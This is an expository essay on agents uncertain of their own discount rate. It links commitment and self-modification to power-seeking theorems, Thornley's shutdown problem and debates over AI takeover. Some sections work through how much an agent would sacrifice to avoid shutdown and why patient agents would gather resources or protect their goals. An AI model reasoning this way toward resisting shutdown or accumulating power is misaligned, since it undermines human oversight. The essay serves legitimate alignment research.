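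A binding promise to build at step 6 raises the 1 percent agent's expected value from 2.98 to 3.429, so at step 0 it should be willing to give up as much as 0.449, almost half of one step's reward, to make the promise. But it will do so only if it foresees that it would otherwise fail to build, and an agent that trusts its own plans doesn't foresee this. Even an agent that wants the promise would rather give up the reward tomorrow than today, because its averaged weight on tomorrow's reward is about half its weight on today's.

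A delay between deciding to build and giving up reward can act as a commitment. Suppose the agent must order the machine one step before it gives up the reward of 1. Ordering now then means building at step 1, which scores 3.21, compared with 2.98 for never building. With this delay, the foreseeing agent places the order within the first 73 steps, whereas without it the agent never builds. The never-building result therefore depends on the agent having to give up the reward as soon as it decides to build. A re-averaging agent may be quite patient in decisions whose sacrifices and benefits all lie some way off, such as signing a contract or setting a budget for later years.

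*Resolute choice* needs no outside device. The agent carries out its plan because it adopted it, even though another plan now looks better. Philosophers of choice over time have long disputed whether this is rational. At step 6 the resolute agent builds for a score of 2.97, although by its present averaging it could get 3.43 by waiting six more steps. The argument for building is that an agent that keeps waiting for this reason at every step will never get the 3.43.

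The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* gives a reason why this defence has force for some agents and not for others. Some agents have large-scale concerns that persist over time, and their series of choices serves those concerns badly. An agent too fragmented to have lasting concerns may be unable to avoid inconsistency. The re-averaging agent is somewhere in between. Its credences never change, but it always cares about the future as seen from the present moment, which keeps changing.

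### Rewriting oneself

An agent that can change its own program can commit more thoroughly. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that intelligent systems will generally protect their goals from change, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system still pursue it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized this argument as a theorem in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). In one of their models, each action also selects the agent's policy for the next step. They prove that the agent makes essentially no changes that alter its behaviour if it correctly anticipates how a change will affect its later actions and judges the results by its present utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reaches a similar result and concludes that the agent will not choose to modify its temporal discounting either.

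Everitt and colleagues assume a single constant γ, so their theorem does not cover the re-averaging agent. The same reasoning implies that this agent should change its program, because the unchanged program will apply a shifted discount function tomorrow and so will not preserve the agent's current preferences. The table gives the averaged scores, at step 0, of several of its options.

| Choice at step 0 | What follows | Score |
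|---|---|---|
| Stay a re-averaging agent | It never builds | 2.98 |
| Act at once as if sure of γ = 0.99 | It builds at step 0 | 2.97 |
| Spend, then become sure of γ = 0.99 | It builds at step 1 | 3.21 |
| Spend, then keep step-0 weights for good | It builds at step 6 | 3.43 |

The agent wants to become patient by tomorrow but not today, and its preferred successor would become patient gradually. In any finite game, that successor is Feinberg and Shwartz's committed agent. An agent that would have procrastinated forever can therefore become the patient agent of the theorem by modifying itself once, without growing any more confident that it is patient.

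Whether the agent installs a successor depends on which ones it can install. If the only one available is sure that γ = 0.99, the agent would rather install it at step 5 than now, and if the agent trusts its plans, it will put off the installation just as it put off building. The successor with step-0 weights gives it no such reason to wait, unless the change itself has drawbacks.

One commenter on the forum post *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences* believes that self-modifying rational agents will soon correct any discounting that gets in the way of their goals. As evidence, the commenter claims that a little education leads most investors to lengthen their horizons by a factor of 10 to 100. But investors can check their horizons against the wealth they end up with. An agent unsure how much it cares about the future has no such outside measure. A change it sees as a correction at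 step 0 looks like a loss at step 6, when it would have preferred to keep spending a little longer.

Strotz thought that this left no neutral answer. A person over time is "an infinity of individuals", he wrote, and asking which of them should be sovereign raises the same difficulty as comparing the welfare of different people. He suggested trusting people's decisions when all the dates involved are some way off. Mr. Smith today is as good a judge as anyone of how Mr. Smith in 1960 should fare against Mr. Smith in 1970, so he may bind himself, as long as the commitment starts a couple of years from now. By that standard, the agent at step 0 could commit itself to building later. Its choice to spend today is harder to trust, because Strotz worried about decisions that bring immediate satisfaction but leave the person worse off later.

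Strotz also argued that people do not bind themselves more often because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities and will give something up to keep their options open. This applies especially to an agent uncertain about its own discount factor. If the 1 percent agent expects to learn the truth by step 7 at the latest, staying free until then is worth at least 3.432, slightly more than the 3.429 from an irrevocable commitment to build at step 6. If it expects to learn the truth only at step 8 or later, it does better to bind itself. It would not have to choose between the two if it could make a commitment that lapsed as soon as it learned its discount factor.

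## Heal and Millner's planner: discount rates as people sharing one resource

In the spend-or-build game, an agent has to make a single choice on behalf of all its candidates. Other resources are easier to divide. An agent unsure of its discount factor could reserve some for the patient candidate and some for the impatient one, as if they were two people sharing a stock. Economists have worked out how a group whose members have different discount rates should use such a stock. In the long run, the most patient member ends up with nearly all of what is left.

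### Dividing the stock

Heal and Millner (2013), in *Discounting under Disagreement*, regard a person's rate of pure time preference as a basic ethical judgement, which others may reject but cannot call incorrect. Their group owns a stock S, such as machinery or a fishery, that grows by F(S) a year. A planner chooses everyone's consumption at every date to maximize

Σ wᵢ ∫ U(cᵢ(t)) e^(−ρᵢt) dt

Here cᵢ(t) is person i's consumption, U is utility, ρᵢ is the person's discount rate and wᵢ is the weight the planner gives them. A plan that maximizes this sum is efficient, meaning that no other plan could make one person better off without making someone else worse off.

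Under the best plan, a little extra consumption at date t adds the same amount to the sum no matter who receives it, so wᵢe^(−ρᵢt)U′(cᵢ) is equal for everyone. If U is the logarithm of consumption, then U′(c) = 1/c and each person's share of consumption is proportional to wᵢe^(−ρᵢt). Weitzman's scenarios have weights of the same form. The group's discount rate is the mean of its members' rates, weighted by their shares of consumption, and it falls over time toward the lowest rate in the group.

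The table applies this to two parties with equal weights, one with γ = 0.5 and the other with γ = 0.99. The last column replaces the logarithm with a utility function that penalizes uneven consumption more heavily. Both functions have the form U′(c) = c^(−η), where η = 1 gives the logarithm.

| Step | Patient party's share of consumption, η = 1 | Group's discount factor to the next step, η = 1 | Patient party's share, η = 2 |
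|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.745 | 50% |
| 1 | 66% | 0.826 | 58% |
| 5 | 97% | 0.974 | 85% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.989 | 97% |

The impatient party gets its share early. Suppose η = 1 and a stock of 102 units does not grow. Each party consumes 1 unit at step 0. The impatient party's consumption then halves at every step, for a total of 2 units, while the patient party's falls by 1 percent a step, for a total of 100. The impatient party receives 97 percent of its total in the first five steps, and the patient party receives 5 percent of its total.

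The impatient party might still object to getting only 2 of the 102 units. If the planner multiplies each party's weight by 1−γ, to give both parties the same total weight over all steps, each party gets 51 units. The impatient party then consumes 25.5 of them at step 0, and the patient party consumes 0.51. In this model, choosing a common scale means choosing how much of the stock each party owns at the start.

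On either scale, the patient party ends up with nearly all of the remaining stock. Under the equal division, it owns 50 percent of the stock at the start, 66 percent after one step and 97 percent after five, because the impatient party uses up its half. After ten steps about 46 units are left, compared with 92 if the agent had been sure of γ = 0.99 from the beginning. An agent that divided its resources this way would therefore accumulate less than a purely patient one, but almost all of what it kept would serve its patient candidate.

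When the stock can grow, a person's consumption rises while the return on the stock, F′(S), is above their discount rate and falls when it is below. The stock can settle only where the return equals the lowest discount rate in the group, and everyone else's consumption then shrinks toward zero. Heal and Millner prove this even for people with different utility functions. In one of their examples, half of the weight is on people with a 2 percent rate and half on people with a 4 percent rate. The stock settles at about 3.7, a quarter higher than if everyone's rate were 4 percent. It would settle at the same level even if the patient people had much less weight.

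This patience can take time to appear. In the same example, a single person whose saving matched the group's would need a discount rate above 4 percent in the early years, higher than any member's.

### Stern, Nordhaus and the price of carbon

In *Agreeing to disagree on climate policy*, Heal and Millner (2014) apply the model to a dispute between the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus. Stern discounts future people's welfare at 0.1 percent a year and Nordhaus at 1.5 percent, which is largely why Stern's estimate of the social cost of carbon was more than ten times Nordhaus's.

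A planner who gives the two views equal weight starts with a discount rate of 0.8 percent. After a century the rate is 0.38 percent if η = 1 and 0.56 percent if η = 2. Because the two views' discount rates are so close, the more patient view takes centuries to prevail.

Heal and Millner recalculated the social cost of carbon with DICE, a model of the climate and the economy associated with Nordhaus, using the US government's scenarios and values of η from 1 to 3. At every η, the planner's figure lay between the figures for Stern's rate and Nordhaus's, because the planner's rate always lies between theirs. The choice of rate matters less when η is high, because the model then heavily discounts damage to future people on the grounds that they will be richer. But even at η = 3, Stern's rate gave a cost 74 percent higher than Nordhaus's. The dollar amounts are now out of date. *Policies, projections,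 and the social cost of carbon*, which uses the 2023 version of DICE, gives a baseline figure of $66 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

### The thrifty and the improvident

Long before these models, Ramsey (1928) described how patient people end up with the wealth. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, he imagines families that live forever and discount the future at different rates. Families whose discount rate is below the interest rate keep saving until they reach "bliss", the highest utility conceivable. The others run down their wealth and borrow, so society ends up in two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

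Ramsey stated this as a condition for equilibrium and did not show that an economy would reach that equilibrium. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved that the most patient household holds all the capital in the long-run steady state of a market economy. Mitra and Sorger, in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, show that in an economy without borrowing this happens after a finite time, much as Feinberg and Shwartz's agent follows its most patient candidate from some finite step on. The impatient households lose their capital but still earn wages.

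These results don't require a planner or comparisons of welfare between households. The impatient households consume their wealth, and the patient one saves. But the population must be fixed. Bouché and Pakhnin, in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, add a steady flow of new households that start with nothing. Depending on the conditions, the most patient households may still own all the capital, or less patient ones may permanently hold some of it.

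### Why a group changes its mind

Heal and Millner's planner has to commit to the plan at the start. If the planner instead recalculates at every step with equal weights, the impatient party always gets half of consumption, and the stock shrinks faster. In the example with 102 units, 59 percent of the stock is left after 50 steps under the committed plan, compared with 37 percent if the planner recalculates. Heal and Millner find it disturbing that such revisions reward impatience.

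They point out that a group has some protection against this. The original plan was efficient, so any later revision leaves someone worse off, and that person can block it if changes require unanimous consent. A single agent has nobody to object on behalf of its patient candidate, unless it has given control of some resources to someone who will.

Jackson and Yariv (2011) show in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that the problem is general. In their example, a couple with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8 choose by adding up their scores, and their choices reverse as the dates approach, as the re-averaging agent's do.

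The couple might try to avoid this by agreeing on a single discount factor between theirs, but Jackson and Yariv prove that this would sometimes go against the wishes of both. An agent that averages its discount factors instead of its scores has the same problem. Suppose it can gain 54 now, lose 150 at the next step and gain 100 at the step after that. The offer is worth 4 at γ = 0.5 and 3.5 at γ = 0.99, the agent's two candidate factors, but −2.2 at their average of 0.745, so the agent would turn it down even though it is worth taking at either candidate.

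Jackson and Yariv prove that if the members all have different discount factors, a smooth rule for valuing shared streams of consumption can respect unanimous preferences and stay consistent over time only by adopting one member's preferences. Millner and Heal (2018, *Discounting by committee*) trace this conflict to a further assumption, that the group applies the same preferences afresh in every period. The committed planner avoids the conflict by dropping that assumption.

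Jackson and Yariv also ran laboratory experiments in which subjects chose payments for other people with different discount factors. The payments came in blue, red and grey tokens, which stood for three successive dates. A blue token was worth 1 cent, a red one δ cents and a grey one δ² cents, where δ was the recipient's assigned discount factor. Nobody had to wait for money, so the subjects' choices depended only on how they weighed the recipients' interests. Three quarters of the subjects were biased toward the present, and fewer than 2 percent were time-consistent.

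Without commitment, the patient candidate may still have considerable influence. Millner and Heal study a series of committees, each of which decides how much of a public asset to consume now, knowing that later committees will do the same. With logarithmic utility, the committees act like one person whose discount rate is the weighted harmonic mean of the members' rates. For equal weights on 1 and 7 percent, this is 1.75 percent, while Strotz's rule for someone who cannot bind their later selves gives 4 percent. The committees would also act on 4 percent if each member's weight were proportional to their rate, because every member's discount factors, multiplied by that weight, would then have the same total over all dates.

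### The median and the favourite

An agent can avoid both inconsistency and the problem of scale by following a single candidate discount factor. The obvious choices are the median, which has at most half of the agent's credence on either side, and the one the agent considers most probable.

Millner and Heal give an argument for the median. If their committees vote on how much to consume now, and members foresee the later votes, the median member's choice beats every alternative, so the committees carry out that member's best plan for all time. This depends on voting on one quantity at a time, because Jackson and Yariv show that majority votes on whole plans can cycle. In a version of their example, three voters with discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1 consider two changes to a constant stream over three steps. The first change is +1, −6, +6 and the second is +2, −6, +3. The voters value the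 first at 1, −0.5 and 1, and the second at 2, −0.25 and −1. Majorities prefer the first change to no change, the second to the first, and no change to the second.

Under the median rule, the most patient candidate no longer dominates. An agent with 1 percent credence in γ = 0.99 and 99 percent in γ = 0.5 spends forever, and would still do so if its credence in 0.99 rose to 49 percent. The rule uses only the order of the candidates, so it needs no common scale. The median is also less sensitive than the favourite to how finely the agent divides the candidates. When the agent with 40 percent credence in 0.99 splits "about 0.5" into 0.49 and 0.51, its favourite jumps to 0.99, but its median moves only to 0.51. However, neither the median nor the favourite depends on the stakes.

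The rules also give different answers when applied to real opinions. For *Discounting Disentangled* (2017), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues asked more than 200 experts about discount rates for public projects. Millner and Heal report that the experts' recommended rates of pure time preference had a mean of 1.15 percent and a median of 0.53 percent. The most common answer was zero, according to Marginal Revolution's *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018). At the mean rate, welfare a century from now counts 32 percent as much as welfare today. It counts 59 percent as much at the median rate and 100 percent as much at the most common one, so following the favourite gives the most patient of the three answers here.

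Millner and Heal find that committees can satisfy their summed preferences better by voting than by trying to maximize the sum. With the experts' rates and logarithmic utility, committees that maximize the sum act as if their rate were 1.15 percent, which is more impatient than they would like, while committees that follow the median vote discount at 0.53 percent. When η is above 1, voting still does better if the asset returns less than about 2 percent a year, but maximizing the sum can do better at higher returns.

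### Planners who expect to change their minds

Millner (2020), in *Nondogmatic Social Discounting*, leaves the disagreement in place and instead changes how each planner treats their own view. A non-dogmatic planner holds one view now but accepts that it may change, and gives weight to what their future self will value. Jaakkola and Millner (2022), in *Nondogmatic Climate Policy*, write the value of a plan to a planner with view i as

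Vᵢ = Uᵢ(c) + γᵢ Σⱼ qᵢⱼVⱼ

where qᵢⱼ is the chance that the planner will hold view j at the next step, and each Vⱼ is the value of the rest of the plan under that view. These planners are time-consistent. They may disagree about every parameter, but they agree on the long-run discount rate, because the view they start from has less and less bearing on the one they will hold in the distant future.

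Suppose the two views are γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, and the chance of switching is 1 in 40 at each step. Both planners then use a discount factor of about 0.966 from one distant step to the next. This is lower than 0.99 because a planner with the patient view may switch away from it. The chance of keeping that view for another step is 0.975, and 0.975 × 0.99 is about 0.965. The long-run discount rate is about 3.5 percent per step, instead of the 1 percent Weitzman's argument would give. Weitzman's result requires each possible rate to be permanent, but a non-dogmatic planner does not regard any view as permanent.

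Jaakkola and Millner found that if planners think their views might change once every 40 years on average, the range of their recommended social costs of carbon shrinks almost fivefold. They note that the range doesn't have to shrink, since two planners who happen to agree on the cost for different reasons can come to disagree when they become less dogmatic.

In the spend-or-build game, the planner with γ = 0.5 spends until the view changes, after 40 steps on average, and then builds. The planner has no reason to prevent the change, because the formula already includes what the later self will value. An agent that judged the change by γ = 0.5 alone would try to stop it, because at that factor building is worth 1.5 and spending forever is worth 2.

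## Turner and colleagues' theorems: when patience leads to power-seeking

The argument that uncertainty about its discount rate leads an agent to seek power ends with the claim that patient agents gather power. Turner and colleagues proved that in certain environments most goals give an agent reason to keep its options open. Some of their results hold however impatient the agent is. Their broadest results, including the one about avoiding shutdown, apply to an agent that maximizes its average reward over all time. The claim that patient agents accumulate resources is a conjecture.

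### Measuring an agent's options

Turner and colleagues begin with an MDP that has states and moves but no rewards yet. A *visit distribution* lists how much time the agent will spend in each state under a given policy, with later visits discounted. The entry for state x is

f(x) = Σₜ γᵗ × P(the agent is in x at step t)

The entries of a policy's visit distribution add up to 1/(1−γ). The policy's value is the sum of each entry times the reward in the corresponding state. The visit distributions an agent can produce from a state are therefore its options there, whatever its goal turns out to be.

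Their example is a small environment in which the agent starts at a fork and cannot return to it. It can shut down, which puts it in a single state forever. It can go right, through an entrance, into a room with two states, where it can stay in either one or move between them. Or it can go left into a similar room, where it can stay in only one of the two states and has to come back from the other at the next step.

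POWER measures how well the agent could do from a state s, averaged over many possible reward functions R:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the value of the best policy for R, and E is the average over the reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The weights on all later steps add up to γ/(1−γ), so the factor in front turns a discounted total into an average reward per step. It therefore scales discount factors in nearly the same way as the rule in the spend-or-build game that gave each candidate the same total weight across time.

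Suppose the reward in each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down gets the same reward forever, which is 1/2 on average, so its POWER is 1/2. In the right room, the agent can settle in the better of two states, and the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3. In the left room, starting from the state where it can stay, the agent gets the better of the two rewards at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on. In between, it is always back in the same state, where the reward averages 1/2. Its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

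| Where the agent is | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.99 | Limit as γ → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Left room | 0.611 | 0.584 | 0.583 |
| Right room | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

A very impatient agent finds the left room almost as good as the right one, because it cares mostly about the next step, and both rooms offer a free choice at that step. The left room's POWER falls as the agent becomes more patient. A position with a POWER of 0.6 at every γ would rank below the left room when γ is under 2/3 and above it when γ is over 2/3. An agent unsure of its discount factor can therefore also be unsure which of two positions is more powerful.

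### What "most reward functions" means

A state's POWER depends on how the rewards are distributed. If the only goals considered reward the agent for shutting down, shutdown has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore take any reward function and look at every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. They call an option better for "most" reward functions if, for every starting function, at least as many reassignments favour it as favour the alternative.

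The proof that going right is optimal for more reward functions than going left pairs each state on the left with one on the right. If a reward function makes left strictly better, swapping the rewards within each pair makes right strictly better, so every reward function that favors left has a matching one that favors right. The right side also has a path with no counterpart on the left, since the agent can settle in either state there, and this path makes right optimal for additional reward functions.

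"Most" reward functions can mean a slim majority. With random rewards as before, the share of reward functions under which going right beats shutting down is 2/3 − a/6, where a is the fraction of the agent's future weight that falls on the step it spends in the entrance. For a known discount factor γ, a is 1−γ, so the share is 58 percent at γ = 0.5 and 66.5 percent at γ = 0.99. Patience makes more difference when the agent can reach more states. If the room had 99 states to settle in instead of two, the same discount factors would give shares of 75 and 98.5 percent.

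With all three options available, an agent that maximizes its average reward goes right for 47 percent of the reward functions, goes left for 29 percent and shuts down for 24 percent. An agent that cared only about the next step would choose each option for a third of them.

### Which results need patience

Turner and colleagues' results for the small environment hold at every discount factor from 0 to 1. If one state's options include a copy of another's, the first state has at least as much POWER for most reward functions. Likewise, if one action leads to a copy of everything another leads to, the first action is at least as likely to be optimal. However, the copy has to match step by step, so one extra step in the corridor to the right room would break it. Turner and colleagues concede that such symmetries are hard to satisfy.

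Their other theorems cover many more environments but assume that the agent maximizes its average reward, the limit as γ → 1. In that limit, the length of a corridor no longer matters, and the agent cares only about which cycle of states it ends up in. Turner and colleagues prove that such agents tend to end up in larger sets of cycles rather than smaller ones, and tend not to end up in any particular resting state if there are others. They therefore tend to avoid shutdown, a resting state from which they can reach nothing else. In Pac-Man, an average-reward agent avoids walking into a ghost for most reward functions, even though most of these functions don't resemble the game's score.

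The theorems cover where an agent ends up but not the path it takes. For example, a robot that tends not to stay idle in the middle of a room may still pause there on its way elsewhere. Turner and colleagues also describe an environment in which gaining POWER is a detour from the optimal path for most reward functions.

POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that strictly gains POWER as γ approaches 1 also gains it when γ is close enough to 1, and how close depends on the environment. Suppose the agent must cross ten states that give no reward before it reaches the two-state room, while the other rewards are random as before. Going to the room is better than shutting down for most reward functions only if γ is above 0.972. It is better for 60 percent of them at γ = 0.99, and for less than 0.1 percent at γ = 0.5.

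Turner and colleagues discuss resource accumulation only at the end of their paper, where they "conjecture that when γ ≈ 1, optimal policies tend to seek power by accumulating resources", at the expense of any other agents. They add that they don't yet formally understand when, or whether, agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), shows how to transfer incentives from one discount factor to another and extends the results from optimal agents to a wide range of decision-making procedures. It also gives lower bounds on the strength of the tendency to seek power. The more power is at stake, the larger the proportion of settings that lead an agent to seek it.

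### Setbacks and permanent losses

If two states can each reach the other in one step, their POWER differs by at most

(c − b)(1 − γ)

where c is the largest possible reward and b the smallest. An agent in the worse state can simply move to the better one, and it loses at most one step's reward on the way. Relative to all later steps, that step has a weight of 1−γ. The same reasoning gives a bound of (c − b)(1 − γᵏ) if the trip takes k steps.

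With rewards between 0 and 1, an agent with γ = 0.99 loses at most 0.01 of POWER by being in the wrong one of two neighbouring states, or at most 0.1 if getting back takes ten steps. Being shut down instead of in the right room permanently lowers its POWER by 0.167. For an agent with γ = 0.5, the bound on the loss from a one-step setback is 0.5, so its current position can matter more to it than a permanent loss.

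The contrast is sharper if the agent measures value in present rewards. A setback that it can undo in one step then loses it less than one step's reward, however patient it is. Being in the right room rather than shut down is worth 0.17 at γ = 0.5 and 16.5 at γ = 0.99. An agent with 1 percent credence in γ = 0.99 and 99 percent in γ = 0.5 values it at 0.33, with each candidate contributing exactly half. That is about double the value it would have if the agent were certain that γ = 0.5.

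### What carries over to an agent that averages

Turner and colleagues assume a single, known γ, but their results that hold for every discount factor also apply, from step 0, to a committed agent that averages over discount factors. The proof matches each path with another that collects the same rewards at the same steps. Two such paths score the same whatever weight each step has, so they also score the same under averaged weights, on any fixed scale.

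The average-reward results apply to a committed agent only once its most patient candidate γ determines its choices, and only if that γ is close enough to 1. They never apply to an agent whose most patient candidate is 0.6. They also don't help if the agent has already made an irreversible choice. In the example with ten unrewarded states, the agent has to decide at step 0, long before an unlikely patient candidate would determine its choices. With 1 percent credence in γ = 0.99, it goes to the room under only 30 percent of reward functions, half as often as an agent that is sure of 0.99. It needs a credence of about 5 percent to go there under most reward functions. With less, it usually shuts down, so the patient candidate never determines its choices.

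Each theorem evaluates a state by the best policy available from it, so extra options can never make a state worse. But a re-averaging agent that foresees that it will not follow its own plans may do better with fewer options, which is why the 1 percent agent in the spend-or-build game would give something up to make a binding promise. Whether such an agent prefers more options or fewer depends on what it expects its later selves to do with them.

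### Growth that tempts impatient agents

Turner and colleagues' theorems are about options, and resources enter only through the conjecture. A simple calculation shows when accumulation pays. Suppose whatever an agent does not spend multiplies by G at each step, and the agent's reward is proportional to what it spends. A unit spent now is worth 1, and a unit kept for n steps is worth (γG)ⁿ. Waiting is better if

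γG > 1

The growth rate therefore has to exceed the discount rate. At γ = 0.99, growth of about 1 percent per step is enough, while at γ = 0.5 the resource has to more than double each step.

Impatience therefore does not protect against power that grows quickly. An agent that halves the value of a reward for every hour of delay would still wait for a resource that doubles every fifty minutes. Making an agent impatient to keep it from gathering power relies on power growing slowly enough in its environment. If the agent has a 5 percent chance per step of losing everything it has kept, the growth needed to make waiting worthwhile rises to 6.3 percent per step at γ = 0.99 and 111 percent at γ = 0.5.

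For an agent that averages over its possible discount rates, waiting beats spending at once only if there is enough time as well as enough growth. The last column of the table gives the shortest such wait for a committed agent with 1 percent credence in γ = 0.99 and 99 percent in γ = 0.5.

| Growth per step | Sure of γ = 0.5 | Sure of γ = 0.99 | Shortest worthwhile wait at 1% credence |
|---|---|---|---|
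| 0.5% | Spends | Spends | None |
| 5% | Spends | Waits | 119 steps |
| 50% | Spends | Waits | 12 steps |
| 200% | Waits | Waits | 1 step |

If the growth never ends, an agent that would wait at all always does better by waiting longer, so no best plan exists. Suppose instead that a resource grows by 5 percent a step until step 150, and that three agents have the same credences, with 1 percent on the patient discount rate. The committed agent keeps the resource until step 150. A re-averaging agent that trusts its own plans spends it at step 32, because the 118 steps of growth left are one too few to make waiting worthwhile. A re-averaging agent that foresees its later choices spends it immediately, because it knows it would otherwise spend it at step 1, and a 5 percent gain is not worth waiting one step.

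The calculation also assumes that each extra unit is worth as much as the last. If the agent's reward is instead the logarithm of what it spends, it spends a fraction 1−γ of its stock at every step, and the stock multiplies by γG. The stock still grows only when γG > 1, but the agent no longer postpones all its spending to the end.

### Paying to stay switched on

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, also links patience to shutdown, but without assuming a distribution over goals or a constant γ. The problem is to design a useful agent that shuts down when people press a button and doesn't try to influence whether they press it. Thornley proves that even minimally patient agents will in some cases sacrifice something early on to prevent or cause a later shutdown. More patient agents will sacrifice more.

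Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. To be of much use, it should prefer discovering 101 facts at step 2 to discovering 50 at step 1. Suppose people will shut it down at step 2 unless it intervenes. If it does not mind whether it shuts down at step 2 or discovers nothing at step 2 and shuts down at step 3, it will give up all 50 facts at step 1 to keep running and discover the 101. The proof chains preferences together, so they must be transitive, complete (the agent can rank any two options), and independent of which other options are available. The agent must also care only about how well it does at each step and when it shuts down.

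The committed agent that averages fits these conditions, and its uncertainty makes it willing to give up more to avoid shutdown. Suppose an agent discovers one fact per step for as long as it runs. To prevent a shutdown at step 10, an agent with γ = 0.5 would give up 0.002 of a fact now, and one with γ = 0.99 would give up 90. An averaging agent with 1 percent credence in 0.99 and 99 percent in 0.5 would give up 0.9 of a fact, more than 400 times as much as an agent certain that γ = 0.5.

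One possible solution Thornley considers is to make agents impatient. This looks promising, but the more impatient an agent is, the less useful it is. People would also have to make interfering with the button require a greater sacrifice than the agent is willing to make, which is harder if the agent itself is unsure of its patience. Another possible solution is to train agents with incomplete preferences. An agent would have such preferences if it refused to put its candidate discount rates on a common scale and preferred one plan to another only when that plan ranked higher under every candidate rate. It would have a definite preference for preventing the shutdown only if doing so meant giving up at most 0.002 of a fact.

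### From avoiding shutdown to taking over

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts the theorems but denies that they support fears of an AI catastrophe. Those fears depend on the strong claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain aims so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. An agent that avoids shutdown might do so to help people, drink green tea or save the whales. Having more POWER means only being better placed to achieve one's goals, and the theorems do not specify those goals.

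The most direct reply is that resources are limited. Turner expects agents with badly specified goals to compete with people for them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes the argument more carefully. If several friends order a pizza together and each would go along with anyone else's suggestion, each has complete power over the toppings, so one person's power need not reduce another's. But when agents want different things and will not defer to each other, one agent's power must at least partly reduce another's. This makes conflict likely for some goals, but it does not show how far an agent would go, and Thorstad is right that the theorems don't either.

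### Counting goals

Thorstad also considers replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move among freely but never leave. Each state could be something harmless, like counting sheep. Dreamland then contains a copy of everything in either room, so by Turner and colleagues' reasoning most reward functions favour entering it. With 98 states and random rewards, an agent that maximizes its average reward would choose Dreamland over the right room 98 percent of the time. If that prediction is correct, adding a Dreamland is an easy way to make agents harmless. If it is wrong because a clever agent would notice that Dreamland's states are all much the same, then the number of states is not a good guide to what agents want.

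The second option is the better reply. The theorems are correct about reward functions that treat every state as separate, but real goals value similar states similarly, so the count should include only outcomes that differ in ways an agent might care about. By that count, the world outside the shutdown state still offers far more outcomes than Dreamland does. But someone then has to decide which differences matter, so the answer no longer follows from the environment alone.

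Thorstad's remaining objection is that we learn little about an agent by reassigning its rewards. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her could in principle have the opposite values, but it isn't luck that they don't. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes increases the number of reassignments that favour crime without making this person any more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues partly concede the point, since designers try to specify good goals and so some reward functions are likelier than others. But they reply that it may be hard to specify goals that don't reward harmful power-seeking.

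The dispute is then about how training affects an agent's goals, which none of the theorems model. Thorstad expects capable systems to learn enough about morality to avoid the worst goals, and reports that GPT-4o, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, refused to infect everyone with tumours for research. But a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an agent would do with real power. Tarsney points out that precise probabilities matter little in deciding whether to worry, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough reason.

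### The price of getting power

Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* argues that the main gap in the case for power-seeking is that power can be worth having without being worth the trouble of getting it. Being a billionaire would help with most of Gallow's own goals, but Gallow values the time it would take to become one more than the money. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no use for advanced technology, because developing it would delay the milk. Both examples depend on patience, because most kinds of power take time to acquire. The growth condition specifies when an agent will spend that time.

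Gallow proves that if an agent's desires are random, and how well one outcome satisfies them is independent of how well any other does, the agent is as likely to prefer one plan to a second as the reverse, even if one of the plans involves seizing resources. Random desires do bias the agent toward some choices, such as those that leave less to chance. An agent that sticks to its plans, or can bind itself to them, is also biased toward choices that lead to more choices later. In Gallow's example, each day the agent can take the prize on offer, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. Most plans involve waiting on the first day, so an agent with random desires will very probably wait.

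Gallow's example leaves out discounting, and adding it changes the result. With ten prizes of random value between 0 and 1, an agent that doesn't discount takes the first prize 10 percent of the time. At γ = 0.99 it does so 14 percent of the time, and at γ = 0.5 it does so 73 percent of the time. A committed agent with 1 percent credence in γ = 0.99 and the rest in 0.5 takes it 72 percent of the time, almost as often as one certain that γ = 0.5. Each prize is received only once, so little value is at stake if γ = 0.99. Gallow adds that matters are more complicated for agents that re-plan at each stage and foresee doing so, as they are for the re-averaging agent.

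Gallow also objects that Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states, so the agent cannot care how it reached them. A real agent that loves calculating the digits of π might not want to stop calculating in order to take over the world, even if the takeover would give it more digits in the end. This is a fair criticism of any prediction that every agent will seek power, but it is less damaging to a prediction about patient agents, because a one-off interruption matters little to them compared with a lasting gain. Gallow's own result depends on treating the values of different outcomes as independent. An agent that likes one outcome will usually like similar ones, which makes resources that help bring about all of them worth more than the proof implies.

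### Two kinds of power, and nearly all of it

Tarsney defines power without reference to rewards over time. One position gives an agent more power than another if it lets the agent bring about a larger set of probability distributions over final outcomes. If a position adds possibilities in every direction, as more money or energy might, then any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will prefer it, and will accept some sacrifice or risk to get there. On this account, patience isn't what makes power attractive, but it affects how much an agent will give up for it, because the sacrifices come early and the benefits late.

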